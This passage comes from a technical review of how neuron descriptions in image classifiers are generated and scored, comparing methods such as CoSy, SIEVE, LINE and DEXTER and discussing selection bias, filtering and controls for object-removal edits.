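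The choice of generator affects the scores. LINE generates images while searching for a description. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran it with two generators and scored both sets of descriptions on images from Stable Diffusion XL. Descriptions found with Stable Diffusion XL reached an average AUC of 0.95, and those found with FLUX, a newer generator, reached 0.93. The two sets did equally well on a test that used only photographs. The higher score therefore seems to come partly from using the same generator for the search and the test.

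Using more images makes the mean activation more precise but takes longer. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so 10 images give an error about 2.2 times as large as 50. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to generate 50 images for each of three descriptions on three graphics processors. At that rate, testing one description for each of the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50 would take almost six days, which helps explain why benchmarks test a random sample of units.

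Kopf and colleagues tested how much the generator's random starting noise affects the score by scoring the correct labels of six ResNet-18 output units with ten random seeds each. The average AUC was 0.998, and the largest standard deviation was 0.004, for the class "beer bottle". The seed made little difference for these correct labels, but scores this close to 1 have almost no room to vary. The score of a mediocre description, for which only some images activate the unit, could vary much more.

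Finally, the controls usually contain some photographs of the described concept. For a single ImageNet class, the effect is tiny. When Kopf and colleagues removed the photographs of the class, the AUC for correct labels stayed the same in all four models they tested, and MAD rose slightly, from 6.46 to 6.59 in ResNet-18. The effect is larger for common concepts. Dogs make up almost 12% of the controls. If generated and photographed dogs activate a dog unit equally, a generated dog will activate it more than a photographed one only half the time, so the correct description cannot have an AUC much above 0.94. Removing photographs of the concept would fix this, but only for concepts that have labels, and no ImageNet label identifies the photographs that show a "short dense coat".

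### True labels against random ones

This score should at least separate a correct description from a meaningless one. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, whose correct descriptions are known. They scored 50 of these units in each of four ImageNet models, once with the unit's own class name and once with a randomly chosen one.

| Model | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
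|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The check succeeds by a wide margin. It also shows that AUC saturates on real units, since MAD doubles from the first row to the last while AUC barely changes. The result requires units to respond to generated images of their class at least roughly as they do to photographs, which Kopf and colleagues examined separately.

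This check is easy to pass, however, because a class drawn at random from 1,000 will rarely resemble the right one. The result therefore does not show that CoSy can tell a unit for poodles from a unit for terriers. Output units are also unusually convenient to test, because each stands for a named class that a generator can draw.

Random labels give a baseline for other scores. Their AUC averaged about 0.5, but for ResNet-18 the standard deviation across units was 0.21, so an AUC of 0.68 for a single unit is only about one standard deviation above the random-label average. Averaging over 50 units gives a more precise score, with a standard error of about 0.03.

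### The benchmark and its ranking

No correct description is known for hidden units. Kopf and colleagues compared three describers, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 50 randomly chosen units from a late layer of each of six models. Each table cell shows the average AUC, then the average MAD.

| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
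| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN comes last in all six models. In three of them, its average AUC is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance with 50 units. In the other three, it is above chance but still low. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this poor performance to abstract descriptions such as "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to depict, so the scores may understate how well MILAN's descriptions fit the units.

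INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are closer than the AUC column suggests. INVERT chooses its label by maximising AUC on labelled photographs, using the same formula that CoSy applies to generated images. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour INVERT. It leads on AUC in four of the six models and ties in a fifth, but CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD in five. MAD is not neutral either, because it tends to favour outliers and narrow labels. Since the ranking changes with the score, these results are a poor basis for declaring a winner.

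A describer's vocabulary also affects its score. Kopf and colleagues had added the datasets' class names to the describers' default vocabularies, which raises scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them and reran the benchmark with 100 units per model. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.87. INVERT's fell by the same amount, from 0.96 to 0.88, even though it could still choose among the ImageNet class names, so the vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The two studies also sampled different units.

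The rerun also tested descriptions on photographs. An image-text model rated how well each photograph fitted a description, and the score was the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest average AUC on generated images, 0.76 against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. On photographs it beat both, with an average correlation of 0.041 against 0.024 for each of them, despite a bug in its code that affected the results for two transformers. All these correlations are very small, so none of the descriptions predicted activations well across the whole dataset. Still, the two tests ranked the methods differently, which is a strong reason to report both scores.

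Scores fell towards the lower layers of ResNet-18, most clearly in MAD, which Kopf and colleagues measured on 50 units from each of layers 1 to 4 and the output layer. Simple patterns are difficult to generate, which may explain part of the fall. But the describers also often gave elaborate object names to layer-2 units that seemed to detect such patterns, and CoSy alone cannot separate the two causes.

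The layer comparison also shows how much the choice of units matters. FALCON normally describes a unit only if enough images activate it strongly and a caption fits them well. In ResNet-18, these rules leave only 7 units in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. Kopf and colleagues switched the rules off to get 50 units per layer, and FALCON scored close to chance. They then repeated the comparison on only the units that FALCON would normally accept, and FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Without this second comparison, the inclusion of units that FALCON was never meant to describe could have explained its poor result.

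### SIEVE and the effect of filtering

Filtering is central to SIEVE, a method by Ji and colleagues, which uses generated images to reject descriptions as well as to score them. The name refers to its three stages, "Select, Hypothesize, Verify".

The first stage selects units with a clear preference. It divides the 99th percentile of each unit's activations on a set of photographs by their median, and keeps the unit only if the ratio exceeds a threshold of 10. For example, a unit with a median of 0.05 and a 99th percentile of 1 passes with a ratio of 20. If the median is 0.3 and the 99th percentile is 0.9, the ratio is 3 and the unit is dropped, because its strongest responses are not far above its usual ones.

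In the second stage, SIEVE takes the 20 top-activating images of each remaining unit, crops each image to its most active region and groups the crops by visual similarity. It sets the number of groups automatically, using a measure of how compact and well separated they are. For each group, SIEVE uses CLIP to pick the two best-fitting phrases from a fixed list. A unit that responds to dogs and cars can thus get separate phrases for each.

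In the third stage, a text-to-image model generates images from each phrase, and SIEVE computes the activation rate:

activation rate = (number of generated images with activation above T) / (number of generated images)

T is the unit's threshold for a strong response, set so that only 1% of the photographs exceed it. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 500 exceed T, and a generated image counts only if it does too. SIEVE then averages the phrases' activation rates, discards every phrase below the average, and recomputes the average over the rest.

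On the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, the final average was 86.29%. CLIP-Dissect reached 57.91% with the same list of phrases, and Describe-and-Dissect reached 51.46%. Ji and colleagues summarise this as about 1.5 times the score of the best earlier method.

Some of that improvement comes simply from dropping the phrases with low activation rates. If five phrases have activation rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, their average is 60%. Discarding the two below the average raises it to 80%, although no phrase has become more accurate. Ji and colleagues describe this filter as part of their own method and do not report applying it to the other methods, whose scores it could have raised a lot. If CLIP-Dissect's activation rates were spread evenly between 16% and 100%, their average would be 58%, about the reported figure, and the same filter would raise it to 79%.

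The paper's own ablation, which removes one component at a time, gives a better idea of the size of the effect.

| Version of SIEVE | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| No unit selection, clustering or verification | 45.57% |
| Without verification | 72.87% |
| Without unit selection | 77.90% |
| Without clustering | 81.52% |
| Complete | 86.29% |

Verification adds 13.4 percentage points, nearly half of the 28.4-point lead over CLIP-Dissect. Unit selection adds 8.4 points by removing units that are hard to describe, which the other methods presumably still had to describe. Clustering, the only one of the three that produces different phrases for a given unit, adds 4.8 points. The components interact, so the lead can't be divided exactly among them, and the ablation doesn't test clustering alone. But without all three, SIEVE does worse than CLIP-Dissect, and most of the full method's lead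 appears to come from filtering.

A comparison that uses neither generated images nor activation rates supports the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues measured how similar each description of a ResNet-50 output unit was to the correct class name. With one list of phrases, SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787. With another, SIEVE scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect 0.794. Output units may gain less from filtering than hidden ones, so SIEVE could still have a real advantage in the penultimate layer, but these scores give no sign of a large one.

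Filtering is still useful to someone who would rather have no description of a unit than a wrong one, but comparing a filtered average with unfiltered ones is unfair. A fair comparison would use the same units and the same filter for every method, score the remaining phrases on newly generated images, and report how many units ended up with no description. A fixed cut-off would also be better than one set at each method's average. If the average before verification was 72.87%, as the ablation suggests, SIEVE would discard a phrase with an activation rate of 70%, while a weaker describer with an average of 45% would keep a phrase at 50%.

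Like any strict cut-off, the top-1% threshold can exclude most true examples. Even for a perfect dog detector, fewer than 9% of the photographed dogs would exceed T. A larger share of generated dogs can exceed T only if they activate the unit more than most photographed dogs do. A narrower phrase, such as the name of the breed that activates the unit most, will pass more easily.

Ji and colleagues also tried SIEVE on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. SIEVE's average activation rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell further, from 56.90% to 43.16%. The generated images lacked the overhead view and textures of real satellite images, so the lower scores may reflect worse descriptions, worse test images or both.

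### Choosing among candidate descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses generated images only to pick the best of five candidate descriptions. It needs no control photographs because it compares the candidates with one another.

The method ranks all 50 generated images, ten per candidate, by activation. It then averages the squares of each candidate's five best ranks, and a lower average is better. Squaring favors consistent candidates. For example, ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 have a better plain average than ranks of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 (6 against 7), but a worse average of squares (86 against 51). The best candidate gets 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0.

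Finally, the method multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the unit's top-activating photographs. This partly defeats the purpose of generating new images. If all the photographs show dogs on grass, a candidate whose images contain grass gains an advantage, whether or not the grass affects the unit. This effect is limited because the candidate ranked second on activation can overtake the first only if its similarity is more than a third higher.

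To measure the benefit of the selection step, Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions of 200 ResNet-50 units on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings for the first candidate on the list with those for the selected one.

| Layer | First candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| All | 3.84 | 3.97 |

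The gain is small, and there is none in the first layer, where Bai and colleagues suspect the five candidates hardly differ. In layer 2, one unit's description changed from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings", which can at least be tested. These ratings may miss part of the benefit. The selection step mainly improves sufficiency, but the raters were measuring coverage if they judged the descriptions against top-activating photographs, as in the paper's main survey.

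The details of the formula seem to matter little. In a separate set of 276 ratings, choosing by the plain average of all ten ranks gave 3.95, the squared ranks alone gave 3.91, and the full formula gave 3.93. The simplest version would probably do as well, and it avoids the comparison with the original photographs.

Describe-and-Dissect always selects one of its five candidates, so if all five are wrong, it returns the least bad one without warning. Bai and colleagues suggest applying the selection step to the top candidates of other describers, and scores from CoSy or SIEVE could provide the warning. Neither remedy helps if the right description is not among the candidates. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low AUC to the earlier stage that crops the photographs, which they say leads to vague phrases such as "various perched creatures". If all five candidates are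 that vague, the method would have to use the measured activations to propose new ones.

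## Searching for descriptions by generating and measuring

Describe-and-Dissect uses measured activations only to choose among five fixed candidates. A search instead generates images from one description, measures the unit's response, and uses the result to decide which description to try next, so it can find descriptions that aren't on any fixed list. But a high score becomes weaker evidence, because the search tries many descriptions and returns the one that scores highest. That description needs a separate test.

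### How LINE searches

LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, keeps a scoreboard of labels, each with the unit's mean activation on images of it. For each unit, it follows these steps:

1. Measure the unit on 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Put the five class names with the highest mean activation on the scoreboard, plus five random class names to widen the search.
2. Generate five images for each of these ten starting labels with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and score each label by the mean activation on its generated images.
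3. Show the scoreboard to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for one new concept of one to three words that generalises or combines the high-scoring ones.
4. Generate five images of the new concept, varying the camera angle and lighting, and add its score to the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until ten rounds are complete.
6. Ask the language model to summarise the top three labels as one concept, score the summary in the same way, and return the label with the highest score.

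The summary becomes the description only if its images activate the unit more than those of every other label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues show a full search for one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62).

| Round | New label | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
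| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The search found a much better label in round 3, but it wasted three rounds proposing labels that were already on the scoreboard. The prompt forbids the language model from repeating its earlier proposals, but not from repeating the starting labels. After round 3, the proposals stayed close to weights and bars, although "pool table" still had the second-highest score. If the unit responds to pool tables as well as weightlifting, the final label is too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can pursue one set of related concepts and neglect the others that a polysemantic unit responds to.

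The search is also slow, taking about seven minutes per unit for this network. Describing all 2,048 channels in the last block would therefore take almost ten days on one high-end graphics processor. In a breakdown of the running time, generating images accounted for 88%.

### What the loop contributes

On the CoSy benchmark, LINE's average AUC across six models, with 100 units each, was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. LINE's lead was widest on the two vision transformers (0.94 against 0.74 for ViT-B/16) and narrowest on the ResNet-18 trained on Places365 (0.93 against 0.89), where the difference in MAD was not statistically significant.

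The language model supplied the winning label for only 25% of units on average, and the rest got an ImageNet class name from the starting scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested a version that skips the loop and returns the best starting label. It reached an AUC of 0.90, so more than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect doesn't depend on the language model's proposals.

The loop matters more when the starting labels are poor. In another test, LINE could draw its starting labels from only a random tenth of the ImageNet classes. The language model then supplied up to 58% of the winning labels, and AUC fell by at most 0.06 in any model. Running the search for 20 rounds instead of 10 also helped. Results improved quickly in the first five or six rounds and only slightly after round 15.

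### Searching with gradients

LINE needs only a unit's activations. An experimenter who also has the network's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how to change an input to raise the activation. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) passes this gradient back through the classifier and a frozen diffusion model to the text prompt. The diffusion model represents each word of a prompt as a vector, and the method adjusts such vectors directly. The resulting "soft prompt" need not correspond to any real word, so the main output is a set of images that someone still has to describe.

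DiffExplainer's images can be revealing. For the "bee" output unit of CaffeNet, an older classifier, it produced flowers without a bee, and for "dog sled" it produced dogs, snow and trees. *DiG-IN* (2023) relies even less on language because it adjusts the generator's starting noise as well as its conditioning. It also returns images instead of a description.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A frozen language model, BERT, fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and a frozen version of Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. DEXTER places one adjustable vector in front of the sentence to influence BERT's choices. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block the gradient, so DEXTER uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. Because the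 gradient was still too weak to work well on its own, DEXTER also records the most successful word for each blank and trains the vector to make BERT choose it.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the finished prompts by generating 100 images from each and counting how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. They used 30 ImageNet classes. For half of these, the most important hidden units respond to context, such as snow for "dog sled", and for the rest they respond to the object itself.

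| Source of the prompt | Context classes | Object classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

DEXTER improved on the class name by about 20 percentage points when the classifier relied on context, but by almost nothing when it relied on the object. So a search is most useful when the obvious description is incomplete.

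DiffExplainer's low score comes at least partly from captioning its results, which can lose details that the soft prompt produced. When Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the images directly on hidden units, DiffExplainer's often activated the units more than LINE's did, and LINE's activated them more on average than DEXTER's. They attribute DiffExplainer's advantage to visual artefacts that raise activation without showing a recognisable concept. Carnemolla and colleagues also found that DiffExplainer's images often turned into abstract patterns, and Pennisi and colleagues report that an unlucky starting seed can lead to unclear images.

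Searching over words makes the output easier to read, but the words can still describe a unit poorly. For five units linked to the class "bathing cap", DEXTER's labels included "look" and "population", which are too vague to test well. LINE labelled a unit linked to "jeep" as "European fire salamander" and one linked to "rifle" as "grand piano", while DEXTER labelled them "truck" and "rifle". These units may be polysemantic, or LINE's starting labels may have misdirected its search. Either way, a high score for "grand piano" does not explain what the unit contributes to recognising rifles.

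Some models are available only through an online service that returns class probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed for such models. At each step, it generates one image, converts the change in the class probability into written feedback, and has two language-model agents revise the prompt. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier recognises the intended class in ten images in a row. Each step takes about 15 seconds, so one class can take more than four hours. UNBOX cannot describe hidden units because the service does not return their activations.

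| Method | Access to the vision model | Photographs needed | Output | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | Unit activations | 50,000, with class labels | Short phrase | Depends on starting labels and may miss other concepts |
| DEXTER | Weights and gradients | None | Words in a fixed sentence | Vague words |
| DiffExplainer | Weights and gradients | None | Images | Abstract patterns and unclear pictures |
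| UNBOX | Class probabilities | None | Ranked list of words | Brief jumps in probability that reflect no stable concept |

Gradient methods also restrict the choice of generator. Every component between the prompt and the activation has to pass the gradient back, which takes a lot of memory. Zaigrajew and colleagues say this often limits these methods to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, while LINE can use newer ones.

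### Lucky images

Some labels score highest in a search because their test images happened to activate the unit unusually strongly. A label's true mean is the average activation over all the images the generator could make from it, and five images give only a rough estimate of that mean. If the activation has standard deviation σ across images of one label, the error in a five-image mean has a standard deviation of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ.

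Suppose ten labels are equally good, with the same true mean and the same σ, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of ten values from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winning label's score will exceed its true mean by about

1.54 · σ/√5 ≈ 0.69σ

If the true mean is 4 and σ is 1, the winner will appear to have a mean of about 4.69, but five new images of the same label will average about 4. This selection bias grows with more labels and shrinks with more images.

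| Equally good labels | 5 images each | 10 images each | 50 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25σ | 0.18σ | 0.08σ |
| 10 | 0.69σ | 0.49σ | 0.22σ |
| 100 | 1.12σ | 0.79σ | 0.35σ |

The bias is smaller if one label is clearly better than the others, because that label would usually win without any luck.

Scoring the winning label again on images made with new random seeds corrects its score but not the choice of winner. If one label's true mean is 0.5σ higher than another's, the worse label will come out ahead about 21% of the time with five images each, and less than 1% of the time with 50 each. A careful search would therefore retest its best few labels on a larger set of images, choose the winner from those results, and use another new set for the final score.

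The search methods handle this problem differently. DiffExplainer draws new starting noise at every step, because a soft prompt fitted to one noise pattern would not work with others. DEXTER averages each word's results over all the steps in which the word appeared, which makes one lucky image less likely to decide the choice. UNBOX is more vulnerable to lucky images because it ranks single words by the class probability of one image each. Carnemolla and colleagues found that many prompts briefly raised the probability without capturing a stable part of the concept.

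LINE uses the same random seeds each time it tests the same label, so "dumbbell" scored 0.72 both times. This makes the search reproducible, but a label that scored high by luck will get the same score if it is proposed again. Such luck does not explain LINE's AUC of 0.95 on the benchmark, because CoSy generates its own 50 images for each final label instead of reusing those from LINE's search.

### A shared generator

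Generating new images from fresh seeds does not help if the generator makes the same mistake in most of its images. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for any picture with a lawn and 0 otherwise, and the generator puts 80% of its dogs on lawns, while only 30% of dogs in photographs are on one. For the label "dog", the unit's output will average about 0.8 on generated images, however many the experimenter makes, and about 0.3 on photographs. A search makes this worse because it compares many labels and favours those whose generated images contain extra things that activate the unit, such as lawns.

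LINE and CoSy both generate images with SDXL, so LINE may find labels that work especially well with that model. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the search with FLUX instead, average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. The FLUX version still beat CLIP-Dissect by 0.09 in AUC, so the shared generator probably accounts for only a small part of LINE's lead.

The test could miss the effect of traits that the two generators' images share. Zaigrajew and colleagues observed that SDXL and FLUX both tend towards stylised images, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's images look more like photographs. If a unit responds to the stylised look, its label could keep its high score after the swap. A stronger test would score both sets of labels with both generators and with a third that has a different style.

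LINE chooses the label with the highest mean activation whichever generator it uses, so it could still describe a dog unit as "poodle" instead of "dog".

### Checking the labels on photographs

To address both problems, Zaigrajew and colleagues also correlated each unit's activations on the validation photographs with scores from SigLIP, the image-text model, for how well each photograph fitted the label. A label that is too narrow should have a lower correlation, because SigLIP will give low scores to some of the photographs that activate the unit. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation also passed both label tests, whereas AUC and MAD failed the test for labels that are too narrow.

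| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, searching with FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE, top three labels joined | 0.96 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE's labels fit photographs better than those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which is good evidence that its advantage does not depend entirely on generated images. Switching to FLUX made almost no difference in this comparison.

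LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect is less convincing. A bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two vision transformers, and without those models its average correlation was 0.058, slightly above LINE's 0.056. Among the remaining models, LINE did better on the two trained on ImageNet, and Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two trained on Places365.

The loop's benefit almost disappears on photographs. The ten rounds and the summary raised AUC by 0.05 but correlation by only 0.002, and in three of the six models, the starting labels alone had the higher correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to LINE's scoring rule, which is more like AUC and MAD than correlation. Among LINE's labels, AUC and MAD were only weakly related to correlation. Much of the loop's gain therefore seems specific to strong activation on generated images.

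Joining the top three labels with "and" helped much more, raising the correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. A single label apparently leaves out much of what many units respond to. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make this their main method because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of near-synonyms.

LINE chooses its starting labels using the ImageNet validation photographs, and the correlation test for models trained on ImageNet uses the same photographs, so that test is not completely independent of the search. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for finding and evaluating descriptions. The overlap does not give LINE an obvious advantage over CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which also choose their labels using photographs, but a new set would make the comparison cleaner.

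UNBOX and DEXTER search without using photographs, so testing them on photographs is more independent. In the UNBOX study, Carnemolla and colleagues measured how well each method's words for a class matched validation photographs of that class.

| Source of the words | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class name | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| DEXTER | 0.42 | 0.36 |
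| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both searches found words that matched the photographs far better than random words did. CLIP-Dissect did much better on ResNet-50, but it had chosen its words using the same photographs. A lower score does not always mean a worse description, because the test measures how well the words fit the class, and the classifier may rely on something else. If an output unit for "bee" responds mainly to flowers, "flower" describes the unit more accurately, even though "bee" fits the photographs better.

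## Adding or removing one concept in an image

Paired edits can show whether an output unit for "bee" responds to the insect or to the flowers around it. A researcher removes the bee from one copy of a photograph and the flowers from a second copy, then measures the unit's activation on the original and both edited copies. Editing tools also make unintended changes, so the experiment needs a control for the effects of editing.

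### Paired differences

A removal experiment has five steps:

1. Choose photographs that show the concept and activate the unit.
2. Edit the concept out of each one, without consulting the unit.
3. Check that the concept has gone and that the rest of the picture is intact.
4. Measure the unit on both versions of each photograph and subtract.
5. Average the differences over all the photographs.

Subtracting within pairs removes most of the variation between photographs. If activations have standard deviation σ in both versions, the two versions have correlation r, and there are n pairs, then

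standard error of the mean difference = σ · √(2(1 − r) / n)

With σ = 3, r = 0.9 and 20 pairs, the standard error is 0.30. Comparing 20 photographs that show the concept with 20 unrelated ones that don't would give a standard error of 0.95, and matching the paired design would take 200 of each. Pairing helps most when the effect is small. If the edit silences the unit, all the edited images have activations near zero and pairing helps little, but an effect that large is easy to detect without it.

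Ten edits of one photograph of a dog on a lawn share the same dog and lawn, so they don't count as ten independent pairs. It is safer to average their differences first, so that each photograph contributes one difference to the analysis.

### Sham edits

Suppose a dog unit has an average activation of 8.0 on a set of photographs, and removing the dogs lowers it to 1.5. Some of that 6.5 drop may come from other changes the editor made, such as softening the grass or shifting the colours. A sham edit can check for this by passing the photographs through the same tool but leaving the dogs in place.

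| Version | Activation | Change from original | Change beyond the sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | | |
| Sham edit | 7.2 | −0.8 | |
| Dog removed | 1.5 | −6.5 | −5.7 |
| Leash removed | 7.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The effect attributable to the dog is 7.2 − 1.5 = 5.7. Correcting for the sham edit matters even more for the leash, reducing its apparent contribution from 1.0 to 0.2.

Sham edits also correct for how researchers choose the photographs. Top-activating images have an unusually favourable combination of pose, crop and texture for the unit, so almost any change tends to lower the activation. A researcher who edits only these images could see a drop whatever they removed.

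The subtraction assumes that both edits cause the same unintended changes to the image. An edit with the instruction to change nothing may alter the image too little to be a good control, since removing a dog also requires generating a patch of lawn to fill the gap. Removing an irrelevant object of about the same size, such as a bush, while keeping the dog is a closer match. Running both kinds of control edit shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

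*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both ideas to models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each picture with Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor that follows written instructions, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. Removing an object changed these probabilities more than a control edit, in which they told the same editor to preserve the picture. They also sorted the removed objects by whether they were relevant to the question.

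### Ways to make the edit

| Method | What replaces the object | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black mask | A flat patch | Adds hard edges, and may keep the object's outline |
| Blur | A smear of the same colours | Keeps colour and rough shape |
| Inpainting | New background inside a marked region | Leaves shadows and reflections outside the region |
| Written instruction | Whatever the editor considers plausible | May alter colours, textures and other objects anywhere |
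| Diffusion guided by the unit | Whatever changes the activation | May alter anything the method doesn't protect |

Masking a concept with a flat patch is quick and leaves every other pixel unchanged, but the patch can itself affect the model's response. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that black pixels can have a meaning in natural images, so it is unclear whether a model is responding to the black patch or to the missing concept. A grey patch cut to the shape of a dog also keeps the dog's outline.

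Inpainting fills the region with something more plausible. The result depends on the mask, as *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) explains. A mask that is too small leaves fragments of the object, and one that is too large makes the model regenerate more of the scene. Shadows and reflections outside the mask remain. LaMa, an efficient and widely used inpainting tool, does not explicitly model these effects, according to *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026). That paper recommends a newer tool, ObjectClear, for scenes with shadows, reflections or several interacting objects.

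Instruction-based editors need no mask and can edit an object and its shadow together, but they regenerate the whole picture. *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) gives examples of errors by two commercial editors. Asked to remove a person, Nano Banana left the person's reflection in a glass surface, and GPT Image 1 altered the floor and walls. Asked to remove a dog and its leash from another picture, Nano Banana did so cleanly, but GPT Image 1 also removed a person's hat. If a unit's activation fell after GPT Image 1's edit, a researcher couldn't tell whether removing the dog, the leash or the hat was responsible. These are selected examples from a paper that promotes a rival method, so they show which errors occur but not how often.

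### Removing a volcano, a steam train and a barometer

Zaigrajew and colleagues used instruction-based editing to check some of LINE's descriptions. They took a random subset of units from the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 and collected photographs from the Places365 validation set that strongly activated each unit. They gave each photograph to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 with an instruction to remove the described concept, then compared the unit's normalised activation before and after the edit.

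Removing the volcano from photographs lowered the activation of unit 1564 to nearly zero, and removing the steam train did the same for unit 549. Minor editing damage is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so these results are good evidence that the activation in those photographs depended on the named object or on something the editor removed with it. Removing a volcano, for example, may also remove smoke, bare rock and a particular skyline. Removing or altering the barometer reduced the activation of a third unit, but this result is harder to interpret because an altered barometer may still look like a dial.

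Results are more mixed across the wider set of examples. The editor failed to remove the concept from two photographs for unit 168 and from one for unit 1099. Most of the edits for unit 489 worked, but activation rose in one photograph out of six, and the editor changed unrelated features. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that someone still has to inspect the edited images by hand.

When they edited more images, they also found that the editor sometimes returned a picture at a different resolution, which may have lowered activations artificially. Resizing both versions to the same dimensions would remove part of this problem, and a sham edit would show how much remained, but the protocol doesn't include one. The results are also individual examples rather than an average drop across units, so they support a few of LINE's descriptions but don't show what proportion would pass a necessity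 test.

### Letting the unit guide the edit

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose what to remove before they measured the effect. *DiG-IN* instead uses a unit's activation to determine what changes. Its "neuron counterfactuals" are real photographs edited to raise or lower the activation of one unit in a ResNet-50 while keeping the main object the same.

The method first finds starting noise and a text conditioning from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph closely. A segmentation model marks the main object, such as a crab. The method then adjusts the noise and the conditioning by following gradients, so as to maximise

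activation − w₁ · (change to the object in the compressed image) − w₂ · (change to the object in the pixels)

Both changes are sums of squared differences inside the object's mask, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the method penalises changes to the object. The background can change freely because it has no penalty. To lower the unit's activation, the method minimises it under the same penalties.

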